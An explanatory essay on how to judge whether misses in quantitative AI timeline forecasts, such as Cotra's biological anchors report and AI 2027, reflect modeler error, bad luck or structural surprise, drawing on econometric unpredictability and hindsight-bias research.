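# Judging Whether AI Forecasting Misses Were Foreseeable

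## How AI forecasts state their uncertainty, and what counts as a miss

A quantitative AI forecast is a published estimate of when AI systems will reach some level of ability, or of how fast something measurable about them will change. Enough time has passed to check parts of some well-known forecasts, and some of the numbers were badly off. It is harder to judge whether the forecaster reasoned poorly, because even a careful person who gives honest odds will sometimes be wrong. People need to agree on what the forecaster claimed and whether the claim failed before they can argue about blame.

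Forecasters in this field rarely guess a date directly. They estimate inputs, such as yearly growth in training spending, and calculate the date from them. Some inputs come with a stated range, which is an interval and the probability that the true value falls inside it. For example, a forecaster might give an 80% probability that spending will grow by a factor of between 1.5 and 4 each year. If the forecaster gives only a single value, such as spending doubling each year, readers can't tell how surprised the forecaster would be if it tripled.

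### The biological anchors report

The best-known example is a report on transformative AI that Ajeya Cotra wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and released as a draft in September 2020. Transformative AI means AI with as much impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra told Filan (2021) on the podcast AXRP that she took this to mean economic growth ten times faster than today's, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. She forecast the year in which somebody could afford the computation to train a single transformative model, which is narrower and easier to calculate than the year in which such growth would begin.

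That year depends on four components: the computation required, algorithmic progress, the price of computation, and spending.

The computation required is by far the most uncertain quantity. Cotra counted it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications on a chip, and started from her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain. He had estimated that the brain performs between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second, with a central value of about 10^15. Engineered things often do worse than their evolved counterparts, so she guessed that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need ten times the central value just to run. Training takes far more computation than running, and no direct conversion exists between the two, so Cotra estimated the training requirement in six ways, her "anchors", and gave each a weight. The medians below come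 from a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research institute. The weights come from Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*; Epoch AI's summary has the short-horizon and long-horizon weights the other way round.

| Anchor | Where the training requirement comes from | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A roughly brain-sized network, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
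| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with feedback after days to decades | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | What all animals with neurons have computed since the first of them | 10^41 | 10% |

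The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are too low.

"Horizon" here is short for effective horizon length, which is how long a model must act during training before anyone can tell whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, while a model that plays StarCraft may wait ten minutes for the game to end. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a different measure called a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. Alexander (2026) compares the two in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and concludes from METR's results that the shortest anchor is ruled out. That seems premature, because a system that learned from word-by-word feedback might still complete tasks that take a person hours. Cotra also told Filan that she would move towards the short-horizon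 anchor if training on a long task took unexpectedly little compute.

The other three components determine when somebody can pay for the computation. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance. Cotra's main source was a study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match a 2012 result had halved about every 16 months. She assumed a longer halving time of two or three years, partly because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but cannot yet do so for a transformative model. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen by six orders of magnitude, and that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025, double every two years after that, and level off at 1% of the GDP of the largest country.

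### From inputs to a distribution of dates

A toy version of the calculation fits in a few lines. Take 10^33 FLOP as the requirement. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, so the training run would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Now let algorithmic progress halve the requirement every three years, and let price and spending follow Cotra's trends. In year t:

required computation = 10^33 × 2^(−(t − 2020)/3)

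affordable computation = spending in year t ÷ price per FLOP in year t

The two meet in about 2041, when the run costs roughly $250 billion. With a requirement of 10^30 FLOP they meet in about 2033.

Doing this arithmetic once gives a single date, with no measure of how uncertain it is. Monte Carlo sampling provides that measure by repeating the calculation many thousands of times. In each run, a program draws a random value for every input that has a distribution, with likely values drawn more often than unlikely ones, and records the resulting date. If 47% of the runs give a date before 2050, the forecast probability of arrival before 2050 is 47%. For a model like Cotra's, each run would pick an anchor according to its weight, draw a requirement from that anchor's distribution, and find the year in which that requirement becomes affordable. Runs that land on the 10% of weight not assigned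 to any anchor get no date.

If a forecaster enters an input as a single number, every sampling run uses that number, so the resulting spread of dates reflects no uncertainty about it. Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, thought Cotra's model was overconfident because she had entered the halving times for price and for algorithmic progress as fixed values.

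Cotra's headline result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052, and almost 80% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had. She warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) that many inputs "aren't pinned down well", and she told Filan that her own distribution was somewhat wider than the model's, since the model might be wrong.

### What counts as a miss

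A forecast misses when the observed value falls outside the stated range or, if the forecaster gave only a single value, far from that value. People also call a forecast a miss before its headline date has arrived, and treating all these cases alike causes much confusion.

The clearest miss is a later measurement that falls outside an interval to which the forecaster assigned a probability. A reviewer can check very little of the biological anchors report this way. Its widest distribution, which by Cotra's account spans about 22 orders of magnitude, is for the training requirement of a kind of model that nobody has yet trained. The report uses fixed values for the quantities people can measure from year to year, such as the price of computation.

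The "2-3.5 years" that Hobbhahn lists as Cotra's halving time for algorithmic progress covers several separate assumptions. Cotra told Filan that she used a different rate for each anchor and allowed less room for improvement where training was already cheap. She attached no probability to the interval, so a measured halving time of eight months would be far from all her values without contradicting any odds she gave.

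There is no agreed standard for when single values like these are "far" off. Every point estimate is off by something, and a large error in an input can have less effect on the forecast than a small error in another. A workable test is to replace the assumed value with the observed one and see whether the answer changes enough for anyone to act differently. Cotra tried a few such replacements during the interview. When she assumed that spending doubled every year instead of at her slower default pace, the chance of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 20% to 25%, which she called "not that huge". Hobbhahn changed several inputs together, including a faster rate of algorithmic progress, a smaller model and different anchor weights, and the median moved from about 2052 to about 2036.

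The headline date, however, has not resolved. The median of 2052 is still 26 years away. Alexander (2026) writes that a timeline centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". He may well be right, but he is comparing it with current expert discussion, which he places between the late 2020s and the 2040s. The newer forecasts draw on more evidence, but they have not resolved either, so their disagreement with the older forecast does not yet show that it missed.

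An early arrival would not settle whether the forecast was wrong either. The model gave about 8% to dates before 2030. If transformative AI came in 2029, a reviewer could fairly report that the central 80% range, which runs from 2031 to some time after 2100, had failed, but would have to add that one outcome in ten should fall below such a range even if the forecaster has the odds exactly right. The reviewer would also have to decide which event to date. Cotra's calculation gives the year when the computation becomes affordable, and Hobbhahn guesses that up to four more years could pass before such a model exists and transforms the economy.

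### When the observed value is itself an estimate

A reviewer can more or less look up the observed value for spending or chip prices, but not for algorithmic progress. Researchers have to infer that rate by comparing models from different years, and their estimates differ widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues of about 3x a year, meaning that the computation needed for a given capability falls to about a third each year. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports that published estimates range from 3x to 60x a year.

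Estimates of AI progress depend heavily on method. A researcher can measure how much less computation later models need to reach the same capability, or how much capability rises when computation is held fixed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tries both. In one group of 12 models of similar capability, the computation needed fell fivefold a year. The second method alone gave yearly gains ranging from 0.1 to 1.6 units on the paper's capability scale, a sixteenfold difference.

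*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that measured gains from algorithmic progress depend strongly on how much computation the models use and which older design serves as the baseline. Computing budgets for notable models have grown about 4.1x a year, so part of what looks like steady progress may come from scale. If so, there is no single yearly rate to observe. A forecaster who wants the rate for a transformative model, which would use far more computation than the models compared, has little to guide the choice of reference point.

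The choice of rate greatly changes the size of the miss because the rate compounds. The assumed halving time of three years is about 1.26x a year, which cuts the required computation roughly threefold over five years. Over the same period, 3x a year cuts it 243-fold and 10x a year cuts it 100,000-fold. The toy calculation above put the date at about 2041, but a rate of 3x gives about 2030 and a rate of 10x gives about 2026. The assumed rate is much too low compared with either, so the direction of the error is reasonably certain, though its size is not.

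When a forecast gives a range, whether it counts as a miss can depend on which estimate of the observed rate is used. If a forecaster had predicted 1.2x to 4x a year, an observed rate of 3x would fall within the range, but 10x would not. Totals also depend on the estimates used to calculate them. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, and Alexander (2026) compares an assumed growth of 3.6x a year with an observed 10.7x. The observed figure includes an estimate of 3.0x for algorithmic progress. If that estimate were 10x, the total would be about 36x.

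### What hangs on the verdict

These judgements have consequences outside the forecasting literature. Cotra told Filan that Open Philanthropy cared most about whether transformative AI had a plausible chance, in the tens of percent, of arriving within 10 to 20 years. If it did, the organisation would put more money into AI risk and spend it on more specific bets. Other forecasters have also built on her work. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE use the same method to set the training requirement. A fault in her method could therefore affect those models too.

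The right response to a miss depends on its cause. If Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress was an isolated mistake, the forecaster can correct that number and keep the rest of the model. If it was a defensible guess that she held too firmly, correcting it doesn't fix the overconfidence, and the forecaster should widen the ranges, including those on inputs that nobody has checked yet. Hobbhahn favours this approach, using distributions instead of fixed halving times.

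If someone else predicted the outcome for good reasons, their next forecast deserves more weight. Hobbhahn did this too. He later wrote that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had shown consistently better intuitions about timelines than his own, and that Kokotajlo's arguments had moved him towards earlier dates several times. But if the odds were sound and an unlikely value came up, the forecaster should change nothing, because rebuilding the model around one result would probably make the next forecast worse.

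## Modeler error, bad luck and structural surprise

Once reviewers agree that a forecast missed, they choose among three verdicts. All three depend on the information set, which is the evidence and arguments the forecaster could have obtained on the date of the forecast. This set excludes anything published later, however obvious it looks now.

A miss is a modeler error if a competent forecaster with the same information set would have avoided it by choosing a different central value or a wider range. It is bad luck if the range was sound but the true value fell outside it, as must sometimes happen with any range set at less than 100% confidence. It is a structural surprise if the process behind the numbers changed and the information set gave no adequate reason to allow for the change.

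Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% range of 1.5x to 4x for yearly growth in training spending, and spending then grows 6x. If she misread the company accounts, the miss was a modeler error. If the accounts supported her range and growth varies a good deal from year to year, the miss may have been bad luck, since even a sound 90% range misses about one year in ten. If a government started paying for training runs under a programme that nobody had proposed when she made the forecast, the miss was a structural surprise. A miss can also have two causes, such as a range that was slightly too narrow and a change that would have pushed growth outside even a sound range.

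The cut-off date can change the verdict. AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario of AI progress published in April 2025, included an estimate of uplift, the factor by which AI tools speed up AI research. AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, later said its estimate for early 2025 was too high and explained that METR had not yet published its study of the question. In that randomised trial, open-source developers took longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools. A reviewer can't hold the study against the forecasters, but she can still ask whether the evidence they had in April 2025 justified their confidence.

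An outcome was foreseeable if competent use of the information set would have given it substantial probability. How much probability depends on the criticism being made. Saying that the forecaster should have expected the outcome means that her central estimate should have been near it, while saying that she should have allowed for it means only that her range should have included it. If one published study had estimated spending growth at 6x and five others had estimated it at about 2x, 6x was not the best guess, but a 90% range that stopped at 4x was hard to justify.

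Critics and defenders of a missed forecast both confuse whether the forecaster should have predicted the outcome with whether her range should have allowed for it. A critic finds an old paper that pointed towards the outcome and blames her for not predicting it, when the paper shows at most that her range should have included it. A defender replies that nobody could have predicted the outcome, which may be true but doesn't excuse a narrow range.

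### How many misses to expect

Before blaming anyone, a reviewer should work out how many misses a careful forecaster would have had anyway. If she gives ten independent 90% ranges and her odds are right, the chance that all ten hold is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so she has a 65% chance of at least one miss. Her chance of three or more is 7%. One miss in ten is therefore not unusual, but three would be a reason to look harder.

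This calibrated forecaster's 90% ranges miss the true value 10% of the time, while an overconfident modeler's might miss it half the time. A single miss is therefore five times as likely if the modeler is overconfident as if the modeler is calibrated. But a reviewer who starts out thinking that one modeler in ten is this overconfident, and the rest calibrated, should raise the probability of overconfidence to only about 36% after seeing the miss.

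Ranges that hold are evidence too. Each one favours calibration by 0.9 to 0.5, or 1.8 to 1, and over ten ranges this evidence accumulates.

| Misses in ten 90% ranges | Probability if calibrated | Probability if ranges cover only 50% | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.9% | 0.1% | 357 to 1 for calibration |
| 1 | 38.7% | 1.0% | 40 to 1 for calibration |
| 2 | 19.4% | 4.4% | 4 to 1 for calibration |
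| 3 | 5.7% | 11.7% | 2 to 1 for overconfidence |
| 4 | 1.1% | 20.5% | 18 to 1 for overconfidence |

The 5-to-1 figure therefore applies only to a range that the reviewer picked before knowing which ranges had missed. A reviewer who searches ten ranges for the one that missed, and then applies 5 to 1 to it, ignores the nine that succeeded. Including them makes the odds 40 to 1 in the opposite direction.

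This assumes that the ranges are independent, and in AI forecasting they rarely are. Predictions about ten benchmarks all depend on how fast models improve in general. In the extreme case, a single common cause makes all ten ranges hold or all ten miss. A calibrated forecaster then has a 10% chance of ten misses, and the overconfident one has a 50% chance, so ten misses favour overconfidence by 5 to 1, just as one miss would. A reviewer who treated the misses as independent would raise 5 to the tenth power and get odds of almost 10 million to 1.

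In most real cases, misses are partly correlated. If the correlation between any two misses is ρ, then n forecast ranges give a reviewer about as much information about the forecaster's miss rate as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ranges. With a correlation of 0.8, ten ranges are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. So a reviewer who adds the well-known miss on the MATH benchmark, a set of competition mathematics problems, to other benchmark misses from the same period may be counting one event several times.

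### Why the outcome alone cannot settle the verdict

Even a large number of independent misses would leave a reviewer unable to tell error from structural surprise. The argument has four premises:

1. If the modeler's range was badly placed or too narrow, a miss was likely.
2. If the process changed in a way that nobody had adequate reason to allow for, a miss was also likely.
3. If the range was sound and the process stayed the same, a miss had only the small probability that the forecaster stated.
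4. An observation supports one explanation over another only to the extent that it was more probable under that explanation.

A miss is therefore evidence against bad luck as the explanation, but it does little or nothing to distinguish modeler error from structural surprise, because a miss was likely under both.

Suppose a reviewer starts with a 60% chance that the range was sound and the process stable, a 30% chance of modeler error and a 10% chance of structural surprise. A miss has a 10% chance of occurring in the first case, where it would be bad luck, and a 50% chance in each of the other two. After a miss, the probabilities are 23% for bad luck, 58% for error and 19% for surprise. The reviewer should now be more confident that the modeler made an error, but only because bad luck has become less likely. Error is still three times as likely as surprise, as it was before the miss.

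Reviewers can usually see how a miss developed over time. If the measurements followed the forecast for two years and then departed from it abruptly, the process probably changed. If they were off from the start, the central value was probably wrong all along. This evidence can rule out a structural surprise by showing that no change took place, but it can't establish one, because a structural surprise also requires that the information set gave no adequate reason to allow for the change. A change that three papers had warned about looks the same in the data as a change that nobody imagined.

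The deciding evidence therefore has to predate the outcome. It includes the data and papers then available, rival forecasts, and the forecaster's own calculations, which a reviewer can check for mistakes. Inferring modeler error from the miss would be outcome bias, or judging a forecast by its result instead of by what was known when it was made.

### Kinds of unpredictability

Economists have worked on the same problem for decades, because their models tend to fail when people most need them. In *Unpredictability in economic analysis, econometric modeling and forecasting*, Hendry and Mizon (2014) distinguished three kinds of unpredictability.

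A quantity x is intrinsically unpredictable relative to an information set I if knowing I does not change its probability distribution D, so that D(x | I) = D(x). The roll of a fair die is an example. Nobody can do better than state the distribution, so if the outcome falls outside a forecast range that correctly reflects that distribution, the miss is bad luck.

Instance unpredictability arises when the distribution has fat tails, meaning that extreme values have a small but real probability in every period. A forecaster may know that probability and still be unable to predict when an extreme value will occur or how large it will be. Such a miss is also bad luck if her range reflected the tails. Hendry and Mizon add that tails are especially hard to estimate because extreme values are rare in the record. A forecaster who assumed a thin-tailed bell curve even though the record contained several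 extreme values has made an error.

A structural surprise requires extrinsic unpredictability, meaning that the distribution itself shifts at a time nobody anticipated, so that D(t + 1) ≠ D(t). Changes in the mean usually damage forecasts most. For example, the average age of death in Western countries has risen from around 40 to around 80 since the Middle Ages, so an 80-year-old who would have been an extreme case under the old distribution is ordinary under the new one.

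Several observations in a row can help distinguish a shift from an outlier. By Chebyshev's inequality, under any distribution with a finite variance, the probability of a value at least ten standard deviations from the mean is at most 1 in 100, so the probability of two in a row is at most 1 in 10,000 if they are independent. But after a shift in the mean, extreme values keep appearing. A single AI model far better than the trend predicts may be an outlier, but several in a row suggest that the trend has changed or that the forecaster had it wrong from the start.

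This scheme has no category for modeler error because Hendry and Mizon classify processes, while whether a miss is an error depends on what the forecaster did with her information. For the same reason, an extrinsic shift isn't automatically a structural surprise. They hold that it must be logically possible to foresee some shifts, and they list sources that might help, including leading indicators, surveys, search-engine data and prediction markets. If such a source gave good warning and a competent forecaster would have used it, her miss is an error even though the process did change.

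They show that a forecaster who lacks some relevant information will be less accurate, but her errors will average out as long as the distribution stays the same. After an unexpected shift in the mean, her errors no longer average out, and she can be wrong in the same direction repeatedly even if she made the best use of everything she knew. A run of forecasts that all underestimated the speed of AI progress is therefore not, on its own, a sign of carelessness.

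A good explanation after the event does not show that anyone could have predicted it. Changes in oil prices explain much of past inflation, but Hendry and Mizon point out that these changes are at least as hard to forecast as inflation itself. A reviewer who traces an AI forecasting miss to a new training method has found its cause, but still needs to ask whether anyone had reason to expect the method.

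### Should every range allow for a break?

A serious objection to structural surprise as a verdict is that trends often break, and every forecaster knows it. Hendry and Mizon themselves say that shifts "remain common" and that measures of uncertainty need to reflect the possibility. The history of past breaks is therefore part of every information set. A forecaster might not have been able to predict a particular break, but she should have made her range wide enough to allow for it. If so, most misses called structural surprises would be range errors.

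A forecaster who ignores possible structural breaks can make her range too narrow. Suppose she builds a 90% range from a steady past trend, so the value lands outside it 10% of the time if the trend continues. If there is a 20% chance of a break during the forecast period, and the value lands outside her range 60% of the time when a break occurs, her true chance of a miss is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. Her 90% range is therefore an 80% range. This is a modeler error, and a reviewer can demonstrate it without waiting for a break.

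The usual reply is that ranges wide enough to cover every structural break would be useless. If effective compute grows by 2x to 4x a year, it will grow between 32-fold and about 1,000-fold in five years. To cover both a complete halt and a dramatic acceleration, a forecaster might widen the yearly range to between 1x and 10x. The five-year range would then run from no growth to 100,000-fold growth, which is too wide to plan a budget around.

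This reply is weaker than it looks, because a range can be correct even if it is useless. If the evidence supports only a very wide range, a forecaster who publishes a narrow one and calls it 90% misleads her readers, even if they welcome it. Some forecasters do publish very wide ranges. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Lifland's central 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. A 43-year range probably frustrates readers who want a date, but it shows how little he thinks the evidence settles.

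Hendry and Mizon doubt that anyone can write down a distribution of breaks once and for all, and their doubt gives a better answer to the objection. The worked example above needed a 20% chance of a break and a 60% chance that a break would carry the value outside the range. A forecaster might estimate such numbers for interest rates or harvests from a long record, but the record for AI is short, and the break that matters may have no precedent in it. She can know that breaks happen without having a good way to decide how far to widen the range. The objection therefore succeeds against forecasters who ignored breaks entirely or ignored a kind of break with a known history. Structural surprise remains a fair verdict when the record gave no guide to the kind or size of the change, though reviewers should expect to reach it less often than forecasters do when explaining their own misses.

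Forecasters can also reduce the problem by stating what their ranges assume. A forecaster might give a 90% range on the condition that the current trend continues, and separately a 15% chance that it won't. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* makes such a condition explicit by stating that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. It acknowledges that the authors had been unclear about this before, and that some of them had been assuming the opposite of what their documentation implied. If forecasters don't give a probability for the condition, though, they can blame any miss on its failure to hold.

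Forecasters can also cope with breaks by revising quickly after one. Hendry and Mizon tested this on Japanese exports, which fell by more than 70% year on year in the financial crisis. A standard model fitted to data up to June 2008 forecast too high while exports fell and too low while they recovered. A simple variant that started from the latest observed change cut the typical error by about a fifth, though it overshot at the turning points and gave no warning of the collapse. Quick revision is a reasonable substitute for a wide range if the user can wait for the next forecast, but a funder making a ten-year commitment can't.

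### AI 2027's graph: an error that needs no outcome

Some errors are visible without any outcome, and AI 2027 contains a clear one. Its authors shared a graph of METR's coding time horizon that was supposed to show the path implied by their timelines model, but the graph did not match the model. A pseudonymous critic, titotal, who examined the model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, pointed out the mismatch, and the authors agreed that the graph was not closely representative of the model's typical trajectory. They still defended the model's main conclusions, although they wrote in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that some of titotal's points had been useful for the model's successor. Anyone could have found the mistake by running the model and comparing its output with the graph.

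*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) measures how much difference the faulty graph made. It compares actual progress with the scenario using a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1x means that reality is keeping up with the scenario and 0.5x means that it is moving half as fast. The time horizon at which AI systems succeed on 80% of coding tasks had grown at 0.66x the pace of the faulty graph, but at 1.04x the pace of a central trajectory from the model itself.

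A reviewer who had only the graph and the outcome would have concluded that the forecast ran about 50% too fast. She might then have looked for a bottleneck that slowed AI down, even though there was none on this measure. If progress had been 50% faster, the graph would have looked accurate despite the mistake.

The 1.04x figure is less certain than the existence of the error. Many runs of the model reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, as the scenario does, and the authors had to choose one as central. They also adjusted the calculation for a new version of METR's test suite. They say their newer model would have given a figure between 0.66x and 1.04x.

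### The overall grade

AI Futures Project estimated that, across all of AI 2027's quantitative predictions, progress to the end of 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. The grades for individual predictions vary considerably. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

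The grade also depends on the averaging method. A simple mean of all 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of them were about computing power. The authors preferred to average within categories first so that computing power would not dominate, which gives between 58% and 66%. This is a sensible way to treat predictions that share a cause, although other groupings would produce different grades.

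Uplift had the lowest grade, at 17%. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that most of the shortfall came from a lower estimate of initial uplift, and much less from slow growth since then. The grade mostly reflects a starting value that the authors revised after METR's study, so it is poor evidence that they misjudged the rate of change.

None of these figures shows that AI 2027 missed a stated range. When the scenario came out, *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of its authors, suggested treating it as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario". On that reading, the authors thought it about 80% likely that reality would move more slowly, so they expected a pace below 1x. Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028 by then, but the team kept 2027 because he still considered it the single most likely year.

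In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised the overall grade to roughly 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. Part of the rise may come from a change in the questions. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which would include the slow SWE-bench result, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. They also called the scenario's mid-2026 section more of a miss, because China had not merged its AI projects as described.

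### Surprise at METR's report

Three months later the same forecasters were surprised in the other direction. METR had spent 11 weeks examining internal data at the AI company Anthropic. It found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was now speeding up progress 1.7 times, which would put this measure five months ahead of AI 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the group's most aggressive, had implied a probability below 4% that the speed-up would be at least that large by November.

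Reactions like this don't by themselves show that the earlier forecast was mistaken, though the blogger thezvi inferred that they do. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he wrote that anyone making a major update because of METR's report had "previously made a mistake". (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) But a doctor who gives a patient a 4% chance of a disease and then sees a reliable positive test should change her mind a great deal, even though her 4% may have been exactly right.

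The low probability counts against the model. If a rival model had given the same result a 40% chance, the observation would favour the rival by at least 10 to 1. Structural surprise looks like a poor excuse, since the forecasters were already modelling acceleration through AI research and were wrong about its speed. The main remaining explanations are modeler error and bad luck, and we have to choose between them using the evidence available in August.

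Some of the evidence pointed towards a faster speed-up. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff put their coding uplift at about 4x on average, up from 1.25x seven months earlier. Kokotajlo saw those figures but used 2x, partly because METR's more recent study had found an uplift of only 1.04x to 1.2x and partly because he thought employees probably overestimate. It was reasonable to discount the survey, but the survey was still a reason to raise the top of his range. thezvi also cites as a warning an Anthropic document that estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x. That document came out after the August forecast, about six weeks before METR's report, so it can't count against the forecast.

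Lifland and colleagues considered both wrong parameter values and flaws in their model's structure as explanations, but reached no strong conclusion. The observed value is also uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the total acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3x to 3x, and warned that growth in the baseline years may have been unusually slow. At 1.3x, the part due to AI would be well below the 1.7x that the model had rated so improbable. Outsiders can't easily narrow this down, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. An Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details could help other developers go faster.

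## How knowing the outcome distorts the verdict

A reviewer who ignores every paper published after a forecast still knows how the forecast turned out. She has to judge how likely the outcome looked beforehand, but people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. It pushes the reviewer towards a verdict of modeler error, because a forecaster whose range excluded the outcome seems careless if that outcome now looks like it was likely.

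### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect in 1975 in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted as Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. The Gurkas had only about 12,000 men, but the mountains suited their raids, and the British commanders were used to the plains. The students then gave a probability for each of four possible outcomes.

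Some students read only the passage. Others read the same passage plus a sentence stating how the war had ended. Fischhoff gave different groups different endings, so most of these students believed a false one. Each group rated the ending it had read as more probable than the students who had read no ending did.

| Outcome | Average probability, no ending given | Average probability among students told of this outcome |
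|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of this experiment, also using a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. Telling participants an outcome raised the probability they assigned to it in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

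The endings also changed which facts the students thought important. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after setbacks. Students who believed that the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among those who believed that the Gurkas had won and 4.3 among those who had read no ending. Similarly, a reviewer searching old papers for warnings knows which warnings came true, so the papers containing them look more important than they did when they were a few among many.

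In his first experiment, Fischhoff did not ask students to ignore the ending. In a second, he gave 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher on average than students who had not read an ending. The result varied considerably between passages. For the Gurka war, students rated only the stalemate with a peace settlement noticeably higher when told it had happened, and they rated two of the other outcomes slightly lower. Fischhoff could find no explanation for this variation except sampling error, which is plausible with groups of 15 to 20.

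His third experiment most closely resembles a reviewer's task. He asked 94 students to guess how other students, who did not know the ending, had answered. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for that outcome than those who had not, so they were crediting others with foresight that came from knowing what happened.

### How large the effect is

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an average effect they called small, a correlation of 0.17. That is equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.35, meaning the two groups' average answers differ by about 0.35 standard deviations of individual answers. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome would give it a higher probability than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

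Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have produced conflicting results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and an effect size (d) of 0.60. In *Hindsight Bias* (2025), one of the failures, Seda and colleagues found no difference among 431 Brazilians in their planned comparisons, and a d of only 0.12 when they pooled everything. The other failure has a very similar title and may come from the same project, so counting it as separate evidence against the effect would be unwise.

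Hindsight bias can persist after a warning. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, explained the bias to their 90 participants before testing them. Participants who had not seen the outcome put its probability at 50% on average, while those who had seen it and been told to ignore it put it at 59%. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe the evidence on experts as mixed and conclude that expertise does not always protect against the bias.

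A small shift can still change a verdict. In one of Fischhoff's therapy cases, the estimated probability of the least likely outcome rose from 6.3% to 12.3% among students who believed it had happened. A sound 90% range leaves out 10% of the probability, so it can exclude an outcome with a 6.3% probability but not one with a 12.3% probability. A reviewer who made the same shift would mistake bad luck for a modeler error.

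### Misremembering, inevitability and foreseeability

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three components. People misremember their own earlier estimate ("I said it would happen"), come to believe the outcome was inevitable ("It had to happen"), or come to believe they could have foreseen it ("I knew it would happen").

Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth tested people's memory of their own forecasts around President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Before the trips, participants gave probabilities for events such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Two weeks to six months afterwards, they tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. Too many of the events they had originally rated as extremely unlikely took place, but almost none of the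 events they remembered rating that way did. Anyone who checked their own calibration from memory would therefore have missed their overconfidence.

Suppose an AI forecaster gave a 15% chance that a model would pass some test by 2025, and a model then passed it. In her post-mortem, she recalls having thought it "maybe one in three". If she published the 15%, any reader can correct her. But forecasters publish only some of what they believed, and they can more easily misremember the rest, such as how firmly they held an assumption or what they took a condition to mean. For example, AI 2027 had several authors, who made different assumptions about a government slowdown. If nobody had recorded who assumed what, each might later have remembered the assumption that fitted events.

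People are more likely to believe an outcome was inevitable when they have a good explanation for it. Roese and Vohs report that people show more hindsight bias when an outcome has a straightforward cause. A surprising outcome can also increase the bias, but only if people find a coherent explanation for it. This is a problem for anyone writing a post-mortem, because the task is to find such an explanation.

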